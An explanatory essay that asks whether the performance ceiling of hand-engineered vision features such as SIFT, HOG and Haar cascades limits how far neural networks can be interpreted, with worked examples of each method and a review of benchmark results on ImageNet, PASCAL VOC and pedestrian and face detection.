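# What the performance ceiling of hand-engineered vision features says about interpretability

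## The argument and the ideas it needs

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to recognise what is in photographs and video. For about fifteen years, until 2012 or so, the best systems for recognising objects relied on hand-engineered features, which are measurements of an image whose formula a person wrote down in advance. SIFT, HOG and Haar cascades are the best-known examples. Neural networks, which get their measurements from training on labelled pictures, then overtook those systems in most recognition tasks. Interpretability is the study of what such networks compute on the inside, and some of its researchers hope to describe that computation in terms a person can follow. The older history gives a reason to doubt how far they can get. The argument has three steps:

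1. If people could fully describe what a vision network computes, they could write the description down as a program, and the program would perform as well as the network.
2. Experts spent years writing down how to recognise objects. Their systems reached a performance ceiling, a level at which more data, tuning or better classifiers stopped helping, and it lay well short of what trained networks later achieved.
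3. So much of what the networks compute may lie outside human description.

"Describe" here means giving a legible description, an account in words, formulas or short code that a person can follow and use to predict what the computation does. The conclusion needs the word "may" because failure to write a program as good as the network shows only that nobody had a full description at the time. Most of the disagreement is about how far one can infer from this that no such description exists.

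The closest published version of this argument is probably AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay against reverse-engineering networks part by part. It points out that the weights of a leading model (the numbers that training sets) fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind runs to perhaps a paragraph. If the paragraph captured the model, the essay reasons, the terabytes would be unnecessary. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could pick out a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". Both points count only against short descriptions. The designers of hand-engineered features could write as much code as their computers could run, and their features still fell behind learned ones, so their record is better evidence than the comparison of file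 sizes.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, an early reading of this history, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) grouped vision with chess, Go and speech recognition as fields where built-in human knowledge helped at first, then stopped producing gains, and was finally outperformed by general methods that exploit growing computing power. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His advice concerned what to build into a system, though, and he did not address whether people can interpret a trained system.

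### From pixels to a score

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three for a colour image. A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, and each one is at best a weak clue to whether the image shows a shoe. A feature is a measurement that combines several of these numbers.

The course notes MIT's *Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) give a tiny example, with a single row of ten pixels in which 1 is lit and 0 is dark:

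0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0

At each position, the filter (−1, +1) multiplies the left-hand neighbour by −1 and the pixel itself by +1, then adds the two. The result is 0 0 1 0 0 −1 1 −1 0 0, which is 1 wherever dark changes to light and −1 wherever light changes to dark, so the filter detects edges. A second filter, (−1, +1, −1), detects isolated dots. Its result is positive only at the seventh pixel, because that is the only lit pixel with dark pixels on both sides. Vision researchers used to spend a lot of time designing such filters by hand.

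A classifier takes features or raw pixels and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "car". Even most of the older, hand-engineered systems were partly trained, because a person wrote the features but the classifier learned from labelled examples how much weight to give each one.

In a neural network, training also produces the features, and a measurement produced this way is called a learned feature. The basic unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero. A layer is a group of neurons at the same stage of the calculation, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

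A convolutional network slides a small set of weights, called a filter, over every position in the image, as in the row of ten pixels, except that training chooses the weights. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* contrasts this with a plain network, which treats the 784 pixels as an unordered list. If somebody shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way and retrained the plain network, it would score as well as before, although a person would see only static. Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. It also needs far fewer weights, since a 5 by 5 filter has 25 for each input channel, while a neuron connected to the whole picture has 784. People designed this structure but left the contents of the filters to training.

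Training starts from random weights. The computer runs labelled images through the network, works out a single number for how wrong the answers were, nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the number, and repeats this many thousands of times. That number is the loss. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{K} y_c^{(t)} \log \hat{y}_c^{(t)}$$

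Here *T* is the number of images, *K* is the number of classes, *y* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the network gives each class. For a single image, the formula reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. An image adds about 0.11 to the loss if that probability is 90%, and about 2.3 if it is 10%. The number of mistakes would not work well as a training loss, because it usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly and so doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight.

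Researchers grade a finished system by counting its mistakes on images that they kept out of training. Torralba, Isola and Freeman (2024), in *Object Recognition*, define the usual measures. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. Top-5 accuracy suits test sets that give each image one label even when several would be fair, as with a photograph of a dog on a sofa. The accuracy gap is the difference in score between hand-engineered and learned systems on the same test.

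Detection is harder to grade because the system has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. Graders typically accept a box if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the system finds. Suppose the test images contain ten cars. A detector with a high confidence threshold reports five boxes and gets four right, for a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. With a lower threshold, it might report twenty boxes and get eight right, for a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. Average precision summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes. It ranges from 0 to 1.

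### Looking inside

Scores measure a network from the outside. To find out what one part contributes, researchers use ablation, which means removing the part, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measuring how much worse the network does. This can show that the part matters, but not what it does. The result can also mislead. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online dialogue between Neel Nanda and several more sceptical researchers, one participant pointed out that any ablation pushes the rest of the network somewhat outside its normal working conditions, so some of the damage may come from that disruption rather than from losing what the part contributes.

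A rebuild-and-compare test is a more demanding check. Researchers use their description of the part, or of the whole model, to write a replacement, then measure how closely it matches the original.

Both methods need parts worth describing, and single neurons often aren't. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They looked for something subtle that the three share and concluded that there was nothing. The usual explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* illustrates this with a layer of three neurons. If the layer represents three features or fewer, each can have its own neuron. With a fourth, the features have to share neurons and can interfere with one another.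 When most features are inactive most of the time, interference is rare and the network loses little by sharing.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo the packing. It turns the outputs of one of the first network's layers into a much longer list of numbers. Its training favours lists in which nearly every entry is zero but from which the original outputs can still be worked out. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will then stand for one thing that a person can name.

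### Inventing and transcribing

The people who designed SIFT or HOG had no successful network to study, so they had to invent features by asking what ought to help in recognising an object, writing a formula for it and trying it out. Someone with a trained network instead has to transcribe what is already in it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and a field that failed at inventing features might likewise do well at transcribing them.

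Olah and colleagues offer some evidence for this. InceptionV1 contains curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved line at a particular angle. Anyone might have guessed that a vision system would have these, and the team understood them well enough to build a working imitation by setting its weights by hand. The network also contains high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. The team had not anticipated these, discovered them by studying the network, and found them confusing at first. The detectors are quite simple once explained, and seem to help find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

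So the ceiling on invented features does not directly apply to transcribed ones. How concerning it still is depends on whether the high-low frequency detectors are typical. Olah and colleagues thought they were, after what they describe as thousands of hours of studying neurons. But they illustrated the claim with a few families of neurons from one network, and even for the curve detectors they reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

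The AI Frontiers essay also draws on Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. A driver, for example, picks one parking space over another and cannot say why. The essay uses the paradox to suggest that a network's reasoning will be just as hard to spell out. The paradox explains at least as well why inventing features by hand failed. Experts could recognise a dog at a glance but could not observe how they did it, so their formulas were guesses about how their own vision worked. Someone transcribing a network needs introspection less, because every weight can be inspected, although the number of weights makes the task difficult.

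### Which premises are open to doubt

The argument uses hand-engineered features to represent everything that people could describe, but they are a narrow sample. The famous ones are compact formulas, mostly about how brightness changes across a small patch, and their designers wanted them to run fast. Nobody in those years wrote a description with thousands of separately understandable parts. A defender of the argument can answer that a person could not follow such a description as a whole, and that trimming it to a readable length would cut the rare and awkward cases, which, according to AI Frontiers, account for much of a model's complexity. Whether the argument holds then depends largely on how long a description can get before people can no longer understand it, and the history of hand-engineered features cannot settle that.

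The premise that effort was not the limit also needs care. Work on hand-engineered features went on for many years, but Lazebnik's lecture *Computer vision*, which goes through the field decade by decade, lists whole lines of work from the 1980s as dead ends and describes the field as "spinning its wheels" for several periods. In her account, researchers undervalued data and simple methods, and for a time they ignored SIFT itself, though she adds that it is not clear whether any of this mattered in the end. Learned features also took human effort. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton that every solution so far, including the learned ones, has required a substantial amount of human ingenuity. Still, if hand-engineered systems had stopped improving even with more data and better classifiers, that would be a true performance ceiling, and more years of the same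 work would probably have helped little. The size of the accuracy gap alone does not show whether this happened.

The argument assumes only that a full description of a model can be turned into an equally good program. The rebuild-and-compare test relies on the converse, that writing an equally good program shows understanding. This is false in general, since a copy of the weights performs exactly as well as the original and explains nothing. Programs with equal scores can also be computing different things. Torralba and colleagues warn that a classifier may do well by recognising only the head of a dog, or by exploiting an accident of the test images, such as a blurred background behind every insect. In a test with that flaw, a program that detects insects and one that detects blur could agree on nearly every picture.

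The argument does need a poor rebuild to be evidence of ignorance, but it is weaker evidence than step 1 suggests, unless the description was meant to be exact. Someone might correctly understand what each part of a network is for and still get the numbers slightly wrong. In a network with many layers, small errors in one layer pass into the next, so the rebuilt program could score badly even though its author understood a good deal.

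## How SIFT, HOG and Haar cascades work

Most recognisers built on SIFT, HOG or Haar features also had a trained classifier, and how much of the system was written by hand rather than fitted to data varied a lot. This matters for the argument because only a performance ceiling on the handwritten part is evidence about what people can describe.

### Haar cascades

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a face detector meant to be fast enough for live video. The detector slides a square window over the picture at many positions and sizes, and decides whether each window contains a face. The 130 test photographs produced about 75 million windows and contained 507 faces, so the detector had to reject nearly every window with little computation.

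Each Haar feature is a difference in total brightness between neighbouring rectangles. The simplest features use two rectangles of the same size, side by side or one above the other. Others compare a central strip with the strips on either side, or the two diagonal pairs in a block of four. The features are named after Haar functions, a family of step-shaped functions. A window of 24 by 24 pixels has 576 pixels but more than 180,000 of these features, because the rectangles can have almost any size and position.

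Adding up the pixels of each rectangle afresh would be slow. Viola and Jones instead computed a table once per picture, the integral image, in which each entry is the sum of all pixels above and to the left, including the pixel itself:

$$ii(x,y)=\sum_{x'\le x,\; y'\le y} i(x',y')$$

A picture with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9 has an integral image with the rows 1 3 6, 5 12 21 and 12 27 45. The sum of the four pixels at the bottom right (5, 6, 8 and 9) is 45 for the whole picture, minus 6 for the top row and 12 for the left column, plus 1 for the top-left pixel, which was subtracted twice: 45 − 6 − 12 + 1 = 28. A rectangle of any size takes four look-ups.

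Viola and Jones left the choice among the 180,000 features to a training procedure called AdaBoost, which works in rounds:

1. Give every training example, face or non-face, a weight.
2. For each feature, find the threshold that best separates faces from non-faces, counting each mistake by the weight of the example. Keep the one feature with the lowest error, *ε*.
3. Multiply the weight of every example that this feature got right by *ε*/(1 − *ε*), rescale all the weights to add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

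If a feature has an error of 0.2, training cuts the weights of the examples that feature classified correctly to a quarter. The misclassified examples then carry half of the total weight, so the next feature has to do well on them. The finished classifier adds up the outputs of all the chosen features, each multiplied by log((1 − *ε*)/*ε*). This multiplier is 1.39 for a feature with an error of 0.2 and only 0.20 for one with an error of 0.45. In the face detector, features from early rounds had errors between 0.1 and 0.3, while those from later rounds had errors between 0.4 and 0.5, which is little better than chance.

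The first feature that AdaBoost selected compares the brightness of the eyes with that of the upper cheeks, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose. In both cases the eyes are usually darker. Viola and Jones called these early selections "meaningful and easily interpreted", although they hadn't put in any facts about eyes. They defined rectangle features that would work for almost any object, and training found the ones that matter for faces. Interpreting those features was a very small example of reading what training had found rather than designing it by hand.

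A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one window in 14,084. At that rate, 75 million windows would give about 5,300 false alarms, and adding features to reduce them would slow the detector. Viola and Jones therefore arranged classifiers in a cascade, where a window rejected at any stage gets no further processing. They set the thresholds low so that almost every face would pass. A classifier with two features could pass all the faces in a validation set and still reject 60% of the windows without faces.

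The rates multiply from stage to stage. Ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 40% of non-faces would pass about 90% of faces and roughly one non-face in 10,000. Viola and Jones trained each later stage with non-faces that the earlier stages had wrongly accepted. The final cascade had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but the detector computed only ten features per window on average. The first stage had one feature and the second had ten.

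### SIFT

David Lowe designed the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) for a different problem, finding the same object in another photograph where it might be rotated, further away or half hidden. *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (Lowe, 1999) introduced SIFT, and *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) refined it into the standard version. The numbers below are from the 2004 paper.

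SIFT starts by choosing which patches to describe. It blurs the image by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, where the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width *σ*. It does this at a series of widths, each *k* times the last, and subtracts neighbouring versions:

$$D(x,y,\sigma)=L(x,y,k\sigma)-L(x,y,\sigma)$$

Here *L* is the blurred image. The difference *D* has a large magnitude at light or dark blobs whose width matches the blur. A pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is the largest or smallest among itself and its 26 neighbours, eight at its own level of blur and nine at each adjacent level. The blur at which this happens gives the size of the blob. If the object appears half as big in another photo, SIFT finds the same blob at half the blur and describes a patch half as wide.

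SIFT drops unreliable candidates, which are those with low contrast and those on a straight edge, where a little noise can move the point along the edge. In one of Lowe's example images, of 233 by 189 pixels, the contrast test reduced the number of candidates from 832 to 729, and the edge test reduced it to 536.

Next, SIFT gives each keypoint a direction. For every pixel around the keypoint, it computes the gradient from the differences in brightness between left and right and between above and below. The gradient is an arrow that points towards the brighter side. SIFT sorts these arrows into 36 bins of 10 degrees each, giving longer arrows more weight, and takes the fullest bin as the keypoint's direction. It measures all later angles relative to this direction, so rotating the photograph doesn't change the keypoint's description. About 15% of keypoints have a second direction nearly as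 strong, and SIFT stores those keypoints once for each direction.

The descriptor summarises the gradients at 16 by 16 sample points around the keypoint. SIFT divides these points into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and, within each cell, adds up the gradient strength in each of eight directions. That makes 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers, compared with 160 in the 1999 version. Because a cell doesn't record exactly where its gradients are, an edge can shift by up to four samples and still count towards the same number. Lowe took this idea from a model of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a given angle anywhere within a small region. In computer experiments that Lowe cites, allowing such shifts raised recognition from 35% to 94% for objects turned by 20 degrees.

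Finally, SIFT rescales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the gradients, and the rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying every pixel by a constant, so simple changes in lighting have no effect. SIFT then reduces any number above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales again, which limits the influence of a few very strong gradients, such as those from glare.

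Each of these steps has a stated reason, but Lowe chose the constants by trial and error. He distorted 32 photographs in known ways and kept the settings that matched the most keypoints. Larger grids or more directions could make matching worse, because the descriptor became too sensitive to distortion. In effect, he was fitting the method to data by hand, but he adjusted only a few numbers.

Lowe's own recogniser had no trained classifier. It stored the descriptors from one or more photographs of each object and matched each descriptor in a new image to the closest stored one. It accepted the match only if the closest descriptor from a different object was clearly further away. This rule removed 90% of false matches and fewer than 5% of correct ones. At least three matches then had to agree on the object's position, size and angle. The system could find a particular toy frog in a cluttered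 scene. Lowe expected that recognising whole categories, whose members can look quite different, would require systems to learn features too, and that future feature sets would contain "both prior and learned features".

### HOG

Pedestrians are a category of that kind. Isolated keypoints suited them badly, Zitnick explains in *The Dark Ages*, a set of lecture slides on the history of object recognition. Clothes vary in texture and backgrounds are cluttered, so a person has to be identified by outline. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) returned to a sliding window. Theirs was 64 by 128 pixels, and they described all of it with gradients much like SIFT's.

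Suppose a pixel's right-hand neighbour is 3 units brighter than its left-hand one, and one vertical neighbour is 4 units brighter than the other. The gradient is (3, 4), with magnitude √(3² + 4²) = 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. HOG has nine bins, each 20 degrees wide, with centres from 10 to 170 degrees. It treats opposite directions as the same, so a dark coat against a pale wall gives the same result as a pale coat against a dark wall. Because 53 degrees is much closer to the bin centre at 50 than the one at 70, HOG splits the magnitude in proportion, adding about 4.2 to the 50-degree bin and 0.8 to the 70-degree bin. Without this sharing, a tiny rotation could move the whole 5 from one bin to another.

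HOG adds up these contributions over cells of 8 by 8 pixels, which gives nine numbers per cell. It then groups the cells into overlapping blocks of 2 by 2 and divides the 36 numbers in each block by their length, the square root of the sum of their squares. If a shadow halves every gradient in the block, the length halves too and the result stays the same. Most cells belong to four blocks, so HOG records them four times, each time divided by the length of a different block. The window holds 7 × 15 = 105 blocks, which give 105 × 36 = 3,780 numbers in total.

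Up to this point a person has specified everything. The classifier then multiplies each of the 3,780 numbers by a weight and adds up the products, and the detector reports a pedestrian if the total is high enough. The weights come from a linear support vector machine (SVM), a training method that minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\;1-y_i f(x_i)\bigr)$$

where *f*(*x*) is the score of a training window and *y* is +1 for a pedestrian and −1 for background. A window adds nothing to the sum if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. The first term keeps the weights small, and *C* sets the balance between the two. Since photographs contain far more background than people, Dalal and Triggs also searched the background images for windows that an early version of the detector got wrong, and used those in further training.

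### From patches to whole images

SIFT produces a different number of descriptors for each photograph, perhaps 2,000 for one of 500 by 500 pixels, but most classifiers need a list of fixed length. *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2004) solved this by sorting the descriptors into types and counting how many fall into each type. The idea came from programs that classify a text by how often each word occurs in it (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2006). The lecture slides *Bag-of-features for image classification* (2017) also trace the method to research on texture, which described a surface by counting its repeated basic elements, or textons.

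The types are called visual words, and a standard clustering method, k-means, finds them without anyone defining them by hand. It starts with, say, 1,000 arbitrary points in the 128-dimensional space of descriptors. It assigns every descriptor from the training images to its nearest point, moves each point to the average of its assigned descriptors, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The final points are the vocabulary. For a new photograph, the program replaces each descriptor with the nearest word and counts how often each word appears, and a classifier uses the 1,000 counts as its input. A word might stand for something like the corner of an eye, but nothing in the procedure ensures that a person could name it.

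The counts ignore position, so a face with its features scrambled could get almost the same counts as a normal one. Zhang and colleagues (2007) describe such methods as "orderless". *Image classification* (Cord, Thome and colleagues, 2012) lists spatial pyramids, which it dates to 2006, as the next step. They restore some of the layout by counting words over the whole image, then separately in each quarter, then in each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 sets of counts, or 21,000 numbers with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

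Fisher vectors, which Florent Perronnin and Christopher Dance introduced for images in 2007, record more about each type of patch. In place of k-means, the program fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training descriptors, so that each cluster *k* has a centre *μ*, a spread *σ* and a share *π* of all descriptors. For a new image with *N* descriptors *x*, it computes two quantities per cluster:

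$$u_k=\frac{1}{N\sqrt{\pi_k}}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma_{nk}\,\frac{x_n-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},\qquad v_k=\frac{1}{N\sqrt{2\pi_k}}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\gamma_{nk}\left[\frac{(x_n-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right]$$

The factor *γ* is the probability that a descriptor belongs to the cluster. Suppose a descriptor is a single number, a cluster has its centre at 10 and a spread of 2, and an image has two patches, at 11 and 13. Visual words would record only the count, 2. Without the scaling factors, *u* is the average offset in units of spread, (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, so the patches lie above the centre. *v* is the average squared offset minus 1, (0.25 + 2.25)/2 − 1 = 0.25, so they lie slightly further from the centre than is typical. Real descriptors have many dimensions, and the program computes *u* and *v* for each one. With 256 clusters and descriptors compressed to 64 numbers, the result is 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers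 per image.

### The deformable parts model

Visual words and Fisher vectors suited the task of naming what a photograph shows. For locating objects, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, extended the HOG detector. A single rigid template copes badly with bodies that bend, so they added smaller templates for parts and let the parts move. One root filter covers the whole object coarsely, and six part filters cover pieces of it at twice the resolution. All of them are grids of weights on HOG features. The score for placing the model somewhere in an image is

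$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=0}^{6}F_i\cdot\phi(p_i)\;-\;\sum_{i=1}^{6}d_i\cdot\bigl(dx_i,\,dy_i,\,dx_i^2,\,dy_i^2\bigr)\;+\;b$$

The first sum measures how well the root filter and the six part filters match the image at their positions *p*. The second is a penalty for each part that sits away from its usual place by *dx* across and *dy* down, and *b* is a constant. Suppose the penalty for some part is 0.1 × (*dx*² + *dy*²), its initial value in training. The part's filter scores 1.2 at its usual place and 2.5 at a spot three steps across and one step down. The penalty at that spot is 0.1 × (9 + 1) = 1.0, which leaves a score of 1.5. This is higher than 1.2, so the model places the part there. It finds the best place for every part in the same way and adds up the results. One object can have several such models. Felzenszwalb and colleagues used two per category, such as one for side views of bicycles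 and one for views from near the front.

The training images had a box around each object but no labels for its parts. The researchers first trained a root filter alone, then used a simple rule to place six parts over the areas where its positive weights were strongest. They then alternated between using the current model to find the best position for each part in every training image and refitting all the weights with those positions held fixed in the images of the object. In the person model, some parts settled on the head and the right shoulder, even though neither was labeled.

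### How much of it a person could read

The table separates the two kinds of content. The counts for visual words and Fisher vectors use the sizes given above. The counts for the parts model assume a root filter of 8 by 8 cells and part filters of 6 by 6 cells, with the 31 features per cell that Felzenszwalb and colleagues used.

| System | What a person wrote | What the computer fitted | Fitted numbers |
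|---|---|---|---|
| Haar cascade | Rectangle shapes, selection procedure, targets for each stage | Which 6,061 features to use, with a threshold, a direction and a vote for each | About 24,000 |
| SIFT matching | Everything, with constants tuned by hand | Nothing; it stores example descriptors | None |
| HOG detector | All steps up to the 3,780 measurements | One weight per measurement, plus a constant | 3,781 |
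| Visual words | SIFT, size of the vocabulary | The words and the classifier weights | 128,000, plus about 1,000 per category |
| Fisher vectors | SIFT, number of clusters, the formulas for *u* and *v* | The clusters and the classifier weights | About 33,000, plus about 33,000 per category |
| Deformable parts model | HOG, number of parts, form of the penalty | Filters, part positions, penalties | About 17,000 per category, half of them mirror copies |

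The written parts count as legible descriptions. A programmer can turn the account of HOG above into about a page of code, and can work out from it, for example, that a uniform shadow will make no difference. But people did not always know why a design worked. Zitnick puts a question mark after "Deformable parts" in his list of reasons for the success of the deformable parts model, and cites a 2012 paper on how important they are.

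The fitted weights were relatively easy to read despite their number. In a linear classifier, each weight multiplies a known measurement, such as the strength of near-vertical edges in one cell, and the product is that measurement's exact contribution to the score. Felzenszwalb and colleagues drew the positive weights of their filters as small strokes and could see what the models represented. One of the two cat models, for example, represented only a cat's face, because many training photographs showed only the face. This explained the detector's poor score on cats. Its 20 most confident mistakes were all correctly located faces, with a box that left out the rest of the animal.

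They also found a simpler formula for HOG. Each cell has 36 numbers, nine directions under four normalisations, and a statistical analysis of a large sample showed that 11 combinations of them held essentially all the information. These combinations had a simple structure, so the team could replace them with 13 sums, one for each direction and one for each normalisation. Detection was just as good with 13 numbers as with 36. Although Dalal and Triggs had designed HOG by hand, it took data analysis to show which parts were redundant.

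Reading individual weights still isn't enough to predict what the system will do. Someone who has seen the outline in a HOG filter can guess that it will respond to upright people and perhaps to lamp posts, but to know how it will classify a particular window, they would have to add up 3,780 products. Viola and Jones interpreted the first two features of their Haar cascade but not the thousands of others, many of which were barely better than chance. Some classifiers of visual words didn't have a weight for each word. The pipeline in *Bag-of-features for image classification* computes distances between images before it trains the SVM, so the score of a new photograph depends on how closely it resembles particular training photographs.

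Step 2 of the argument, that experts spent years writing down how to recognise objects, therefore needs correcting. Except in Lowe's matching system, which recognised particular objects, they wrote down only how to measure patches of an image. Fitted numbers determined what the measurements implied about faces, pedestrians or cats. A category recogniser written entirely by hand would presumably have done worse, so in that respect the record understates how hard the task is to describe. But the accuracy gap is also harder to interpret, because the systems on both sides contain thousands of fitted numbers that nobody had put into words. The gap is between systems that fitted only the later stages, using fixed measurements, and networks that fitted the measurements as well.

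## How large the accuracy gap became

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers labelled with over 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, an annual contest used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every team had the same training images, and the organisers scored all entries on the same test images by top-5 error, which is 100% minus top-5 accuracy. The organisers' report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), covers the first five years, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists later winners.

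| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC, winner | SIFT and texture features, SVM | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox, winner | Fisher vectors, linear SVMs | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo, runner-up | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto, winner | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, winner | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
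| 2015 | ResNet, winner | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, winner | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

The accuracy gap in 2012 was 9.8 percentage points, which luck in the choice of test images can't explain. When the organisers resampled those images many times, they got 99.9% confidence intervals for the error rates of 16.0% to 16.8% for Toronto and 25.7% to 26.7% for Tokyo. Two more hand-engineered entries, from Oxford and Xerox, finished just behind Tokyo with error rates of 27.0% and 27.1%.

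The best hand-engineered score did not improve from 2011 to 2012, but this is weak evidence of a performance ceiling because it covers only one year and the organisers changed some of the categories in between. The later rows of the table are also weaker evidence about hand-engineered features than they appear. By 2013 the vast majority of entries were convolutional networks, so the error rates from 2014 onwards come from new networks, and few people were still trying to improve the hand-engineered systems they are compared with. A trained person has an error rate of about 5% on this task.

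*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, which has 60 million weights and takes raw colour values as its input. The paper also reports results on the 2010 test, where the change of categories does not affect the comparison. The final version gives a top-5 error of 17.0% on that test, against 28.2% for NEC's winning entry. (An early abstract, still on the conference website, gives 18.9%.) So the gap was about 10 points in 2012 and 11 on the 2010 test.

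### Finding objects in PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC is an older and smaller benchmark in which systems have to locate objects from 20 categories. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), the average precision for each category averaged over all 20. Progress on this benchmark had slowed before neural networks arrived. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) described the gains of 2010 to 2012 as small and attributed them to combining existing systems or making minor changes to successful ones. On the 2010 test, the deformable parts model scored 33.4%. The leading entry when the paper was published scored 40.4% and combined a deformable parts model with a second system that divides the image into regions.

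Their own detector, R-CNN, kept much of the older machinery:

1. A standard procedure called selective search proposes about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object of some kind.
2. The program stretches the contents of each box to 227 by 227 pixels and runs a copy of AlexNet on them. It keeps the 4,096 numbers that a late layer produces.
3. A linear SVM for each category scores those numbers, much as in the HOG detector.

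R-CNN scored 50.2%, or 53.7% with an extra step to adjust the box edges. The most useful comparison is with a University of Amsterdam system that started from the same box proposals. It described each box with several colour versions of SIFT, sorted the descriptors into 4,000 visual words and counted them over a spatial pyramid. This gave about 360,000 numbers per box, which a more flexible, non-linear SVM then classified. The system scored 35.1%, 15 points below R-CNN's 50.2%, although R-CNN used a simpler classifier and about a hundredth as many numbers.

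The gap varied widely between categories. R-CNN's biggest leads over the deformable parts model were on dogs (66.6% against 17.8%), cats (65.9% against 27.0%) and birds (46.7% against 13.1%). On buses it led by only 3 points, and on bottles it was 5 points behind until the team added the box adjustment. The deformable parts model's template of edges with a few movable parts apparently suited buses much better than curled-up dogs.

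### Faces and pedestrians

By 2015 the older face benchmarks had become too easy. On one set of 205 photographs, the best detector had an average precision of 97.2%. In *WIDER FACE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) therefore collected 32,203 harder photographs containing 393,703 faces, half of them only 10 to 50 pixels high. They tested the Viola-Jones detector, a deformable parts model, a detector that used gradients and colours, and a convolutional network called Faceness. All four scored below 75% on the easy part of the test and below 30% on the hard part. A network called *PyramidBox* (2018) later scored 95.6% on the easy part and 88.7% on the hard part.

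The rise of almost 60 points on the hard faces is weak evidence about the quality of the features. Yang and colleagues tested the four detectors without retraining them on the new photographs, whereas PyramidBox learned from the benchmark's own training images, which include tiny and half-hidden faces. Faceness already used learned features in 2015, yet it was only slightly more accurate than the two better hand-engineered detectors. Much of the later improvement must have come from suitable training images and better network designs.

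In pedestrian detection, by contrast, hand-engineered features stayed ahead for several years after AlexNet. The main benchmark, Caltech, consists of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. Its score is the miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image.

The leading detectors there descended from Viola and Jones's. They turn the image into ten "channels": six for gradients in different directions, one for overall gradient strength and three for colour. Then they add up each channel over many rectangles, and AdaBoost builds small decision trees from the most useful sums. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the Viola-Jones detector missed 95% of pedestrians on this benchmark and the first channel detector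 missed 56%. Omran and colleagues combined an improved version with information about motion and about people walking in pairs, which cut the miss rate to 22.5%. Deep networks then missed about 37%, roughly the same as deformable parts models and basic channel detectors. Omran and colleagues saw "no clear evidence" that networks were good at learning features for pedestrians, at least from pedestrian images alone.

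In January 2015, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele reduced the miss rate to 18.5% with the same ten channels (*Filtered Channel Features for Pedestrian Detection*). This was half the miss rate of the best network they knew of. Their detector, Checkerboards, passes each channel through 39 to 61 small filters, which are simple patterns of plus and minus ones such as stripes and chequered squares. These did slightly better than filters designed around the shape of a person. Filters with random patterns came close, and a detector that merged the best of several random sets matched the 18.5%. Having a few dozen different filters mattered much more at this stage than the designers' knowledge of what people look like, which added very little.

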